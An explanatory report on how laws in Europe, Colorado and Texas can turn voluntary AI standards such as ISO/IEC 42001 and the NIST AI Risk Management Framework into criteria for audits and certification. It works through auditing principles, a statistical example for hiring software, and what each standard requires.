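# Voluntary AI standards as the technical basis for mandatory audits and certification

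## What are voluntary AI standards, and how can a law use them?

A voluntary AI standard is a published document of requirements or guidance for building, testing or managing artificial intelligence, which nobody has to follow unless a law or contract requires it. Two that come up often in discussions of AI regulation are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation should manage its work with AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. There are hundreds more, and *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) draws on an analysis of over 500.

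Companies adopted these documents voluntarily, to improve their internal practices or to reassure customers. Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have since begun to require audits or other checks of AI developers and systems. Auditors need criteria to check against, and writing them from scratch takes years, so legislators tend to use existing standards. It is unclear whether documents that firms were free to ignore can serve as the basis for compulsory checks, and the answer depends a good deal on how the law uses them.

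### Who writes the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental organisations in Geneva. According to the policy institute CEPA, they write standards for everything from hair dryers to household utensils. They work together on information technology, and their joint committee on AI published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Committee participants come largely through national standards bodies, which are the members of ISO and IEC.

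Europe has its own pair of standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries. When CEN and CENELEC adopt a European standard, every member must give it the status of a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The foreword to the European edition of an ISO/IEC standard states this duty. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, also writes AI standards and runs a certification scheme.

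All these bodies work by consensus. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, defines it as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but unanimity is unnecessary. The procedural rules of ISO/IEC add that substantial objections must be resolved. ANSI, the institute that oversees standards committees in the United States, expects a member who votes against a draft to give reasons and, if possible, wording that would remove the objection. This procedure favours text that every important party can accept, which suits a voluntary guide but may cause difficulty when an auditor has to apply the text to someone who doesn't want to fail.

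NIST, by contrast, is part of the US Department of Commerce. It consults companies, academics and the public, but it decides what goes into its framework without a vote by a committee of outside interests. ISO's definition of a standard, as quoted by the health-data body HL7 UK, requires both consensus and approval by a recognised body. On a strict reading, the NIST framework might not count as a standard, but lawmakers still cite it alongside ISO's standards.

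### From a requirement to a certificate

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) sets out standard vocabulary for auditors. It defines conformity assessment as any demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a product, a process, a person or an organisation. A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation, and it can be detailed or general.

Suppose a standard requires a company to assess the risks of every AI system before release. When an auditor decides to measure a company against that requirement, it becomes a criterion. The auditor then gathers evidence, such as a list of last year's releases, the signed and dated risk assessment for each, and interviews with the people who signed. After comparing the evidence with the criterion, the auditor might conclude that the company conforms, or that it released three systems with no assessment on file.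 If the outcome is good enough, a certification body issues a certificate, which is a third party's written statement that the company meets the requirements. Because readers of the certificate may reasonably wonder about the certifier, an authoritative body formally recognises that the certifier is competent and impartial, a step called accreditation.

According to ISO/IEC, the requirements come before the audit so that the auditor can obtain the relevant information. If auditors have to work out during an audit what "assess the risks" means, they are partly writing the requirement themselves, and two auditors may write it differently.

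ISO/IEC 42001 already has a system of certification and accreditation. Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and award certificates. In January 2026, the British Standards Institution became the first certifier accredited for the standard by UKAS, Britain's accreditation service. CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the companies with certificates. It says a certificate confirms that a company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks, but does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. The NIST framework has no official certificate.

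Assessments are classified by who performs them, whatever they cover. In a self-assessment, or "first-party" assessment, an organisation examines itself or its own product. ISO/IEC still classes the work as first-party if a consultant does it on the organisation's behalf and under its control. A customer that checks its supplier is a second party because it has an interest as a user. A regulator that enforces product law on the public's behalf is also a second party. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object, and only a third-party assessment can lead to certification.

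Testing a system also differs from auditing an organisation. Testing uses a set procedure to determine a characteristic of an object. A tester might run a lending model on ten thousand past applications and compare the rejection rates for men and women. Someone auditing the lender's management system would ask whether the lender has a procedure for running that comparison, whether staff followed it, and what they did about the results. The quality of a bank's records doesn't establish whether its model is biased. Schiff makes a similar distinction between standards that prescribe processes and standards that set outcomes. Following a process is easier to verify but encourages box-ticking, while outcome targets leave firms more freedom but can be hard to audit or easy to game. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so a certificate against it covers how an organisation runs its processes.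 A law meant to regulate how a particular model behaves would need to require more than that certificate.

### Five ways a law can use a standard

A voluntary standard gains legal force only when a legislature, regulator or court uses it. These uses differ mainly in who has to prove what and in what happens to a firm that ignores the standard.

The most direct method is to copy the standard into the law or cite it there as a requirement. A firm that ignores the standard then breaks the law, even if its product is safe. Standards committees know that this can happen. The cover sheet of a draft guide, ISO/IEC's *Recommended practices for standardization by national bodies of ISO and IEC* (2018), reminded reviewers that national regulations may one day refer to the drafts under review. In an enforcement case, the government normally has to prove that the firm fell short of the standard, but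 a law can instead require the firm to demonstrate conformity before it sells anything. Copied text stays the same until the legislature amends it, whereas citing the "latest version" lets the standards body change the legal requirements without a vote in any parliament.

A presumption of compliance is less strict. The law sets its own requirements and presumes that anyone who follows a particular standard meets them. The European Union does this with harmonised standards, including under its AI Act. CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the European Commission's request. A firm must show that it followed the standard, and the authority must then prove that the firm still fails the legal requirement. A firm may legally ignore the standard, but it must then show in its own way that it meets requirements that are often very general, and many firms will find it cheaper to follow the standard.

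A law can impose a duty and make following a named standard a legal defence. If the government accuses a firm of violating the duty, the firm can defend itself by showing that it followed the standard, which it ordinarily has to prove. Ignoring the standard is not an offence, and the only consequence is that the firm lacks this defence if the government brings a case. A company that thinks enforcement is unlikely therefore has little reason to follow the standard.

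Some laws require "generally accepted" practice without naming a document, as is familiar in accounting. Such a rule keeps up as practice improves, but a breach can be difficult to prove. Whoever alleges one must establish what practice is generally accepted, usually with expert witnesses, and then show that the firm departed from it. A prominent voluntary standard is useful evidence of accepted practice, but it is not conclusive, and a firm that ignored it may still comply with the law if it followed another method that its peers respect. This approach works well in fields with long-established practices. In AI, there are hundreds of overlapping standards, and two honest experts could easily disagree about which of them, if any, the profession has accepted.

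Finally, a court can use a standard without any instruction from the legislature. In common-law countries, a person who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and can offer a published standard as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. This evidence does not shift the burden of proof or bind the court. A firm that ignored the standard will have to explain why, but it can argue that its own precautions were as good. A firm that followed the standard fully can still lose if the court decides that reasonable care required more.

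### The defences in Colorado and Texas

The legal defence was going to be tested in Colorado. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the Colorado AI Act, required developers of high-risk AI systems, and the "deployers" that use them, to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It relied on the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 in two places.

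One was a duty on most deployers to run a risk-management programme. The programme had to be reasonable in light of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, as well as the deployer's size and the sensitivity of its data. This was a soft form of citation, because deployers had to have a programme but could depart from the documents if the result was still reasonable.

The other was the defence, which required more than following the standards. The firm had to have discovered and cured the violation as a result of feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), or an internal review. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance" with both the latest NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or with one that the attorney general had designated. The firm bore the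 burden of proof, and the defence applied only to actions by the attorney general, so it did not affect anyone suing under other laws.

The defence did not depend on a certificate or an outside auditor. A firm that followed ISO/IEC 42001 could have produced a certificate anyway. Nobody officially certifies against the NIST framework, so a firm that followed it would have had to assemble its own evidence of compliance and hope that the attorney general or a judge agreed. Deployers could also carry out the act's impact assessments and annual reviews themselves, which is known in conformity assessment as first-party work, although Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (May 2026) referred to the act's "bias audit requirements".

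No court ever interpreted these provisions. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024, and the legislature later delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026. After a federal lawsuit was filed, the attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending, according to *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a guide by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes the original act as "never implemented".

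The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027, and names neither NIST nor ISO. It focuses on notices to consumers, records, correction of wrong data and human review of adverse decisions. It drops the risk-management programme and the defence. Instead, a firm gets sixty days to cure a violation after the attorney general sends notice, if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. Firms that violate the act knowingly or repeatedly have no right to that period, and the provision expires in 2030. Complying with the new act is not a defence under any other law.

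The implementing rules were still in draft in late October, when the US Chamber of Commerce complained that businesses would see final rules only shortly before the start date (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Any company that sought ISO/IEC 42001 certification to use Colorado's defence now cannot use the certificate for that purpose.

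Texas has a rather unusual standards-based defence in force. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code that took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits, among other things, developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way intended to encourage people to harm themselves. The attorney general must give notice and cannot sue a firm that cures the violation within sixty days and documents the cure. After that, penalties range from $10,000 for a curable violation to $200,000 for an uncurable one, with additional daily penalties for continuing violations.

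A defendant escapes liability if it discovers the violation in one of four ways: through feedback, through testing such as red teaming, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review process. A firm can rely on internal review if it "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the main framework, or with another recognised framework. The drafting is clumsy, but this condition seems to apply only to internal review. Strangely, the defence would then cover a firm that finds its violation by red teaming, even if it follows no standard, but not a firm that follows the profile faithfully and discovers nothing.

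Summaries often miss this distinction. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA*, a law firm's guide to the act, lists substantial compliance with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a safe harbour in its own right. The statute's wording is narrower, and it refers to the framework's profile rather than the framework itself.

The burden of proof is also unclear. The Texas Legislature attached no condition to the presumption that a defendant used reasonable care, so a firm benefits from it whether or not it has read any NIST document. The chapter does not specify who must prove that a violation was discovered, though ordinarily the party raising the defence would. It also does not define substantial compliance. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts more than two hundred suggested actions in the Generative AI Profile, and it is unclear how many of them a firm must take to comply substantially.

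## What does an auditor need a standard to say?

An auditor who has to decide whether a firm "substantially complies" with more than two hundred suggested actions must first work out what would count as non-compliance. Accountants have long dealt with this problem, because clients ask them to check many things besides financial accounts, such as greenhouse gas emissions or anti-bribery procedures. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for that work, requires the auditor to determine whether the criteria are suitable before accepting a job.

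Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, apply a similar approach to AI, drawing on their experience at BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits. They want audit criteria to be verifiable or observable, and clear enough for auditors to reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence they can get. A risk assessment can end in an open-ended list of concerns, but they argue that an external audit needs a definite outcome, such as a pass or fail, so that other people can act on it.

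### Five tests for criteria

The IAASB lists five characteristics of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. A law requiring any system that sorts job applications to be "appropriately accurate" would do badly on most of them.

Criteria are relevant if they produce information that helps readers of the audit report make decisions. A regulator worried about unfair rejections learns little from the number of applications a system can sort per minute. Criteria are complete if they leave out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions. For an employer, a limit on wrongly rejected applicants is incomplete without a limit on wrongly accepted ones, because a system that accepts everybody would pass.

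Reliable criteria let different auditors reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. "Appropriately accurate" fails most clearly on this point, because one auditor might measure the share of all applications that the system sorts correctly, while another measures the share of qualified applicants that it rejects. If only 50 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, a system that rejects everyone sorts 95% of applications correctly but rejects every qualified applicant.

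Neutral criteria produce unbiased information. A vendor that can pick its accuracy measure after seeing the results will tend to pick the one that makes its product look best. Understandable criteria produce results that the report's readers can follow. The IAASB separately requires that those readers have access to the criteria.

ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, suggests that auditors check whether a law is too vague by asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under it. If they could, the company's management has to write a "basis of preparation" explaining how it applied the law and why, and the auditor gives an opinion against both the law and this explanation. This is sensible when a company wants to inform its investors, but in a compulsory audit it lets the company write part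 of the criteria it is audited against.

The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from a law or from a recognised expert body with a transparent process, unless something indicates otherwise. However, ICAEW considers even ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, unsuitable for assurance until someone converts it into control objectives specific to the company.

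If the criteria are unsuitable and can't be fixed, the auditor must normally refuse the job. If a law requires the auditor to accept, the auditor can't state in the report that the work followed ISAE 3000. An auditor who discovers the problem halfway through must consider withdrawing, and one who continues must give a qualified or adverse conclusion or decline to give one. Alternatively, the auditor can examine only those aspects for which suitable criteria exist. A legislature can therefore require an audit under vague criteria, but the accounting profession will not recognise the result as assurance.

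### Drafting a requirement that a firm can fail

The ISO/IEC drafting rules for standards, set out in Part 2 of its directives (ISO/IEC, 2021), distinguish requirements, which use "shall", from recommendations, which use "should". Anyone who claims to conform to a standard must meet all its requirements without deviation. A recommendation suggests a suitable course of action without ruling out others. If a standard states that a vendor "should" test its system on recent applications, a vendor that never ran the test can still conform. A legislature that makes the standard compulsory has to decide whether the recommendations become compulsory too.

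A sentence needs more than the word "shall" to be auditable. The directives permit only requirements that someone can verify objectively, and they prohibit phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective. "Appropriately accurate" has the same defect. The directives also prohibit requirements about a product's lifetime or reliability if no known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. By the same logic, a committee could not simply require an AI system to remain safe for ten years.

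ISO/IEC 17007, published in 2009, advises anyone who writes documents for conformity assessment, including regulators. It recommends stating requirements as results, with limiting values and tolerances where appropriate, and stating the method for checking them. Different assessors should then reach comparable conclusions. The second edition, issued in February 2026, keeps comparability as one of its five principles and advises that a document's scope specify, at least implicitly, the object the requirements apply to.

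An AI standard can easily be vague about what is being audited. A hiring product may combine a language model from one company, software from another that turns the model's output into a score, and a cut-off score that the employer chooses. If the employer raises the cut-off, the same software rejects more people who are qualified. A regulator would learn little about those rejections from a certificate that covers only the model. The standard therefore has to specify whether its requirements apply to the model, the finished product, the employer's use of it or the vendor's management system.

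ISO/IEC 17007 also advises drafters to keep requirements for the object separate from rules about who assesses it and what kind of certificate they issue. According to a 2024 draft of the second edition, users of a voluntary standard want to combine the same requirements with different kinds of checks. One regulator might accept a vendor's own declaration, while another insists on an independent certifier. The standard can include sampling and test methods in their own section when assessors need them to get repeatable results. This separation lets lawmakers adopt the technical content and choose the assessor themselves. However, a well-drafted standard may then contain nothing about the auditor's independence, and the law has to supply those rules.

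Standards need to define evidence with similar care. For the hiring system, a standard might require the vendor to keep the test data, the system's decision on each applicant, the judgements about who was qualified, and the software version. How much detail the auditor needs depends on who does the testing. In what Lam and colleagues call direct assessment, the auditor tests the system. In indirect verification, the company runs the tests, and the auditor examines the resulting evidence and the quality of the procedures. Lam and colleagues accept that direct assessment may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping, but they prefer indirect verification, partly because auditors may lack the distance to judge their own tests. This argument has some force, but an auditor who doesn't test the system depends heavily on the company's records, so a standard intended for indirect verification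 should specify those records closely.

Auditors rarely examine every record, so they also need a rule for choosing which to examine. If a company released 40 systems last year and four have no risk assessment on file, an auditor who picks five systems at random will miss all four about 57% of the time. Picking 20 at random reduces that chance to about 5%. These calculations don't apply if the company picks the systems.

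When an auditor finds a gap, the standard should help the auditor judge how serious it is. An unsigned form and a missing risk assessment may breach the same clause, but few people would consider them equally serious. Certifiers of management systems commonly distinguish minor nonconformities, which a company can correct under a plan, from major ones, which block the certificate until the company fixes them. Accountants ask whether an error is material, meaning roughly whether it could change the decisions of people who rely on the report. Without such a rule, one auditor may fail a company that another would pass with a comment.

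### Reasonable and limited assurance

Two auditors can apply the same criteria but do very different amounts of work. In a reasonable assurance engagement, as the IAASB defines it, the auditor reduces the risk of approving something materially wrong to an acceptably low level, and gives a positive opinion, such as that the system meets the criteria. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and gives a weaker conclusion, usually that they found nothing to suggest that the system fails the criteria.

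Neither reasonable nor limited assurance is a guarantee, because audit evidence is usually persuasive rather than conclusive. The two levels differ mainly in how far the auditor checks beyond what the company provides. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must evaluate the design of the relevant internal controls and do more than ask staff whether the company has put them in place. For limited assurance, the auditor need only consider the process the company used to prepare its information.

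For the hiring system, an auditor giving limited assurance might read the vendor's test report, interview the team and follow up on anything odd. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably also rerun part of the test, trace some results back to the original applications and confirm that employers use the version the vendor tested. If a law requires an "audit" without naming a level, the auditor can give only limited assurance, which is cheaper, and many readers of the report will not notice the difference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a dedicated scale of "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of leading AI companies.

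Vague criteria are still a problem at a lower level of assurance. According to ICAEW, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance.

### Process criteria and performance criteria

Wherever possible, ISO/IEC also prefers to specify a product's performance rather than its design. In the directives' example, a committee would require a table to pass certain tests of stability and strength, rather than to have four wooden legs. This leaves manufacturers free to develop better designs. For similar reasons, the directives usually call for tests on the final product instead of requirements about the manufacturing process.

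The main argument for performance criteria in AI is that they concern the system itself. An applicant cares whether the software wrongly rejects qualified people, and a limit on wrong rejections addresses that directly. The vendor can meet the limit by any method, so the criterion can still apply if the technology changes.

The directives acknowledge that performance criteria can require complicated, costly and lengthy testing, and warn drafters not to omit important features by accident. In AI, it is often unclear whether a test measures the right thing. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, says it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A committee would also need a different performance criterion for each use, because a limit on wrong rejections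 is useless for a system that summarises medical notes.

Process criteria adapt much more easily. A standard can require every provider to set an accuracy limit suited to the system's purpose, test against it before release, and record the results. The same requirement covers hiring software, medical summaries and products not yet invented. Process criteria are also useful where a final test would miss important defects. The directives allow for this, and give pressure vessels as an example where someone may need to inspect the manufacturing process.

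However, a vendor could satisfy such a standard by setting a limit of 30% wrong rejections, measuring 25% and filing the report. Schiff observes that many standards combine the two kinds of criteria, requiring sound procedures and measurable performance where feasible. For the hiring system, a performance limit would prevent the vendor from choosing 30%, and a process requirement would make it retest after each update. Where nobody has a credible test, process criteria may be all that a standard can include, and lawmakers who rely on them should not promise the public more than sound procedures.

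### A 2% limit on wrong rejections

Suppose a standards committee turns "appropriately accurate" into a performance criterion that the system must reject at most 2% of qualified applicants. An auditor tests the system on 1,000 qualified applicants, and it rejects 14, or 1.4%, which looks like a pass.

The 1,000 applicants are only a sample, however, and the limit is meant to protect everyone who applies. A system with a true error rate of exactly 2% would make 14 or fewer errors in about one such sample in ten. To allow for luck, the auditor can calculate a one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate. This is the rate *p* at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

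P(14 or fewer errors in 1,000 applicants, if the true rate is *p*) = 0.05

When the cases are independent, the binomial distribution gives the probability of each number of errors. Using it to solve the equation gives a *p* of about 2.2%. This is above 2%, so the test has not shown compliance. If the auditor instead tests 2,000 qualified applicants and finds 28 errors, the observed rate is still 1.4%, but the upper bound falls to about 1.9% because chance affects the observed rate less in a larger sample. The system therefore passes.

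| Qualified applicants tested | Wrong rejections | Observed rate | Confidence level | Upper bound | Compliance shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% | 95% | about 2.2% | No |
| 2,000 | 28 | 1.4% | 95% | about 1.9% | Yes |
| 2,000 | 28 | 1.4% | 99% | about 2.1% | No |

As the last row shows, a system with the same 28 errors fails if the standard requires 99% confidence. A stricter level makes it harder for a bad system to pass by luck, but it also fails more good systems unless their vendors pay for larger tests. This statistical confidence is different from the auditor's level of assurance. The 95% level accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled, so a vendor that deleted difficult cases before the test could still obtain a low upper bound on the error rate.

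The result of an audit also depends on who bears the burden of proof. At 95% confidence, a vendor can show compliance only if there are at most 12 errors in 1,000, while an authority needs nearly 30 to show a violation. With 20 errors, neither can prove its case, so the side that has to prove it loses.

The standard also has to define a qualified applicant. The term could mean someone who meets the advertised minimum requirements, someone experienced recruiters would interview, or someone who would do the job well. The last definition is probably closest to what employers want, but nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have performed. Recruiters' judgements are easier to obtain, but they contain mistakes, and a few can change the result when the limit is 2%. If recruiters wrongly label 20 unqualified people in the sample of 2,000 as qualified, and the system correctly rejects all 20,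 the auditor counts 48 errors instead of 28. The apparent error rate is then 2.4% instead of 1.4%, so the system fails even though its true error rate is within the limit.

The choice of test data can change the result just as easily. A vendor might use applications it trained the system on, or applications for a job that is unusually easy to screen. It might also test repeatedly and submit the best result. A system with a true error rate of exactly 2% has roughly a 4% chance of passing any one test, but a vendor that draws twenty separate samples has a better than even chance of at least one pass. The standard should therefore specify where the applications come from, who draws the sample and whether the vendor must report every attempt. Cost limits what the standard can require, because if one applicant in five is qualified, finding 2,000 qualified people means judging about 10,000 applications.

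An average can also hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 qualified applicants are over 55, and they account for 20 of the 28 wrong rejections. The system then wrongly rejects 10% of qualified older applicants and about 0.4% of the others, yet it still meets the 2% limit overall. A regulator concerned with age discrimination would need a separate limit for each group, and larger samples to check it.

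Finally, the result belongs to a particular version of the system. If the vendor replaces the language model a week after the audit, or the employer raises the cut-off score, the measured rate may no longer apply. Taking these choices together, a more usable requirement might read:

> The tested version of the system, at the cut-off score in use, shall wrongly reject at most 2% of qualified applicants. Two trained recruiters, who cannot see the system's decisions, shall judge whether each applicant meets the advertised minimum requirements, and a third shall settle any disagreement. The assessor shall draw at least 2,000 qualified applicants at random from the past year's applications, excluding any that the developer used for training, and shall report every test. The system passes if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its wrongful rejection rate is 2% or less. The provider shall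 arrange a new test after any change to the model or the cut-off score.

Even this text sets no limits for separate groups or for accepting unqualified people. Two testers who follow it faithfully may still get somewhat different results.

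## Do the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 give auditors enough?

The sample requirement for hiring software fixed a limit, a sampling method and a rule for passing. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 contain nothing that specific, because both are meant for every kind of organisation and AI system. ISO/IEC 42001 does at least contain requirements that a company can fail to meet, whereas an auditor who had only the NIST framework would find it hard to fail any company.

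### How the NIST framework works

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets policies, assigns responsibilities and trains staff. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, whom it might affect and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests for those risks and tracks them. Under Manage, it decides what to do about them, including whether to release the system.

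The functions break down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each of which describes a desirable state of affairs. Under GOVERN 1.6, for example, the organisation has a way of keeping an inventory of its AI systems, which an auditor can check quickly. Under MEASURE 2.11, the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results, so a company that found severe bias and documented it would satisfy the subcategory. If the company considered the risk a high priority, it would then have to plan a response under Manage, but the responses NIST lists include accepting the risk.

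Organisations can also choose which subcategories to apply. NIST expects some to select a few and others to adopt them all, and it says that the actions are not a checklist. It also invites organisations to use as many or as few suggestions as they find relevant from the Playbook, a companion website of suggested actions. This suits a voluntary guide, since a charity with one chatbot doesn't need everything that a bank needs. But a company that adopted 20 of the 72 subcategories would be using the framework as NIST intended, and an auditor would have no basis for objecting that it left out the other 52.

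### Trying to fail a company on MEASURE 2.6

Suppose a law made all 72 subcategories of the NIST framework compulsory. MEASURE 2.6, which concerns safety, is one of the more demanding. Imagine a company whose software reads the notes of patients arriving at an emergency department and flags those who need a doctor immediately. Under the framework's Map function, the company has listed the obvious risk that the software will miss an urgent case.

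| What MEASURE 2.6 calls for | Evidence that the company fell short | What the auditor would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Regular evaluation for the safety risks found under Map | The company never tested for missed urgent cases | How often is "regularly"? |
| A demonstration that the system is safe | The company released the software with no safety tests | How safe is safe? |
| Remaining risk within the company's risk tolerance | The software misses 1 urgent case in 100, and the company's documented tolerance is 1 in 200 | Was the tolerance reasonable? |
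| An ability to fail safely, especially beyond the system's knowledge limits | Given a child's notes, software built for adults answers "not urgent" instead of alerting a nurse | Which unusual cases should the test include, and how many failures are too many? |
| Safety metrics that reflect reliability, monitoring and response times | Nobody recorded how long staff took to respond when the software failed | What response time is acceptable? |

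An auditor could therefore prove some failures, mostly where the company did nothing or broke one of its own rules. The risk tolerance matters most, because the same test result would have been a pass if the company had set the tolerance at 1 missed case in 50.

NIST states that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. Laws and industry norms can influence the tolerance, and where no guidelines exist, the organisation should define a reasonable one itself. NIST concedes that there may be contexts where nobody can yet settle the tolerance and a risk management framework is not readily applicable. In the emergency department, the company chooses the tolerance even though patients bear most of the risk.

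The company could also relax its tolerance from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 after a disappointing test. Another subcategory, MAP 1.5, calls for a documented tolerance, so a careful auditor might notice the change and ask who approved it. But NIST expects tolerances to change over time and has no rule about when they can. A company that never documented a tolerance would fail MAP 1.5, but the auditor would have no figure to compare with the 1 in 100. That would make the company harder to fault on that part of MEASURE 2.6 than one that had documented a tolerance.

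The Playbook gives the auditor more evidence to ask for. For MEASURE 2.6, NIST suggests stress-testing the system under heavy load and under conditions similar to past accidents, rehearsing the response to an incident, and regularly comparing the test results with the risk tolerance. However, several of the Playbook's questions about documentation begin with "to what extent", and an auditor who has to pass or fail a company needs to know how much is enough.

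Saparning (2026) similarly complains in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that a company can follow the NIST framework completely and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital. Saparning proposes scoring each planned use of a system on five scales, including risk and human control, and refusing permission if any score falls below a legal minimum. But the proposal leaves the hard part, choosing those minimums, to each jurisdiction.

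An organisation or industry can make the NIST framework more specific by writing a "profile", which adapts it to a particular use, such as hiring. A target profile describes the outcomes the organisation wants to reach, and a current profile describes where it is now. An auditor could use the target profile as the criterion and report the gap between the two. If the organisation writes its own target, this has the same weakness as letting it choose its own risk tolerance. A regulator could instead write one target profile for all emergency-department software, with a maximum rate of missed cases, but the regulator would then be doing most of the work of setting a standard.

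### The Generative AI Profile

The best-known profile, which Texas refers to in its legal defence, is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024). It covers systems that produce text, images and other content, and describes twelve risks that they create or worsen, including help with chemical or biological weapons, confidently stated falsehoods, leaks of personal data and easier hacking.

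The profile is more concrete than the main framework about what can go wrong, but it is also voluntary, and its coverage is uneven. NIST says the suggested actions mainly address governance, tracing the origin of content, testing before release and disclosing incidents, which were the focus of the public working group that informed the profile. NIST also left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems because it wanted to cover only risks for which evidence already exists.

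That choice has dated the profile. It cites research finding that language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine would. NIST limited this finding to the models of the time and recommended continued monitoring, so an auditor in 2026 would need fresh tests of current models. NIST also attributes some of the difficulty of estimating risks to the "generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety", which may explain why it set no numerical limits for the twelve risks.

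### A framework under revision

The text of the NIST framework is changing. According to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for companies that use the framework, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, but the four functions stay. Several parts of the 2023 text look vulnerable to removal, including a Govern category on workforce diversity and a Measure subcategory on the environmental effects of training models.

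NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page confirms the revision and announces a concept note, released in April 2026, for a profile on critical infrastructure. In December 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft successor, the Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The illustration accompanying the announcement still shows the four functions.

NIST can revise its guidance, and guidance on AI needs revision to stay useful. But if a law gives legal force to the latest version, a policy change in Washington can alter what a company in Texas must show in its defence. Auditors would need to record which version they used, and a company might have to redo work that satisfied the previous version.

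NIST is also working on how to test AI systems. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), published in August 2026, sets out a four-stage method for building a set of tests around an organisation's own objectives. This should help companies that don't know where to begin. But two makers of emergency-department software could follow the method carefully and end up with different tests, so a regulator couldn't rely on it to compare their products.

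### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 gives an auditor a much firmer basis than the NIST framework, because a company must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10 to be certified. These clauses follow the same structure as ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security.

Clause 4 requires the organisation to decide which of its activities the management system covers. Clause 5 requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, including how the organisation assesses and treats risks. Clause 7 covers staff competence, resources and documents, and clause 8 covers carrying out the plans. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and clause 10 requires the organisation to correct any problems it finds. If the emergency-software company had never held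 an internal audit, it would fail clause 9 even if its software was good.

Annex A of the standard lists specific measures, called controls. Dhiman counts 38 of them under nine objectives. They include channels for staff to report concerns, records of where data came from, plans for monitoring a system in use, and division of responsibilities with suppliers and customers. One control requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate an AI system and which criteria it will use, but the standard does not set those criteria.

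A company doesn't have to use every control in Annex A. It compares the controls it needs for its own risks with the Annex A list and writes a *statement of applicability*, which justifies each control it includes or excludes. It can also add controls of its own. Suppose the emergency-software company excludes the controls on suppliers because it builds everything itself. An auditor who finds an invoice for a language model licensed from another firm can reject the exclusion. The auditor would find it harder to challenge an exclusion based on the company's judgement that a risk is small, because the company also chose the method for judging risks.

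The statement of applicability is therefore one of the most informative documents in the certification process. Companies seldom publish it, so a hospital that sees the certificate usually can't tell which controls the company applies.

### From the first audit to the certificate

A certifier carries out the initial audit in two stages. In the first, auditors mostly read documents to find out whether the company is ready for the second. They review the proposed scope, the AI policy, the method for assessing risks and the statement of applicability. They also check whether the company has planned and performed internal audits and management reviews. A company that has written its policies but not yet used them may have to postpone the second stage.

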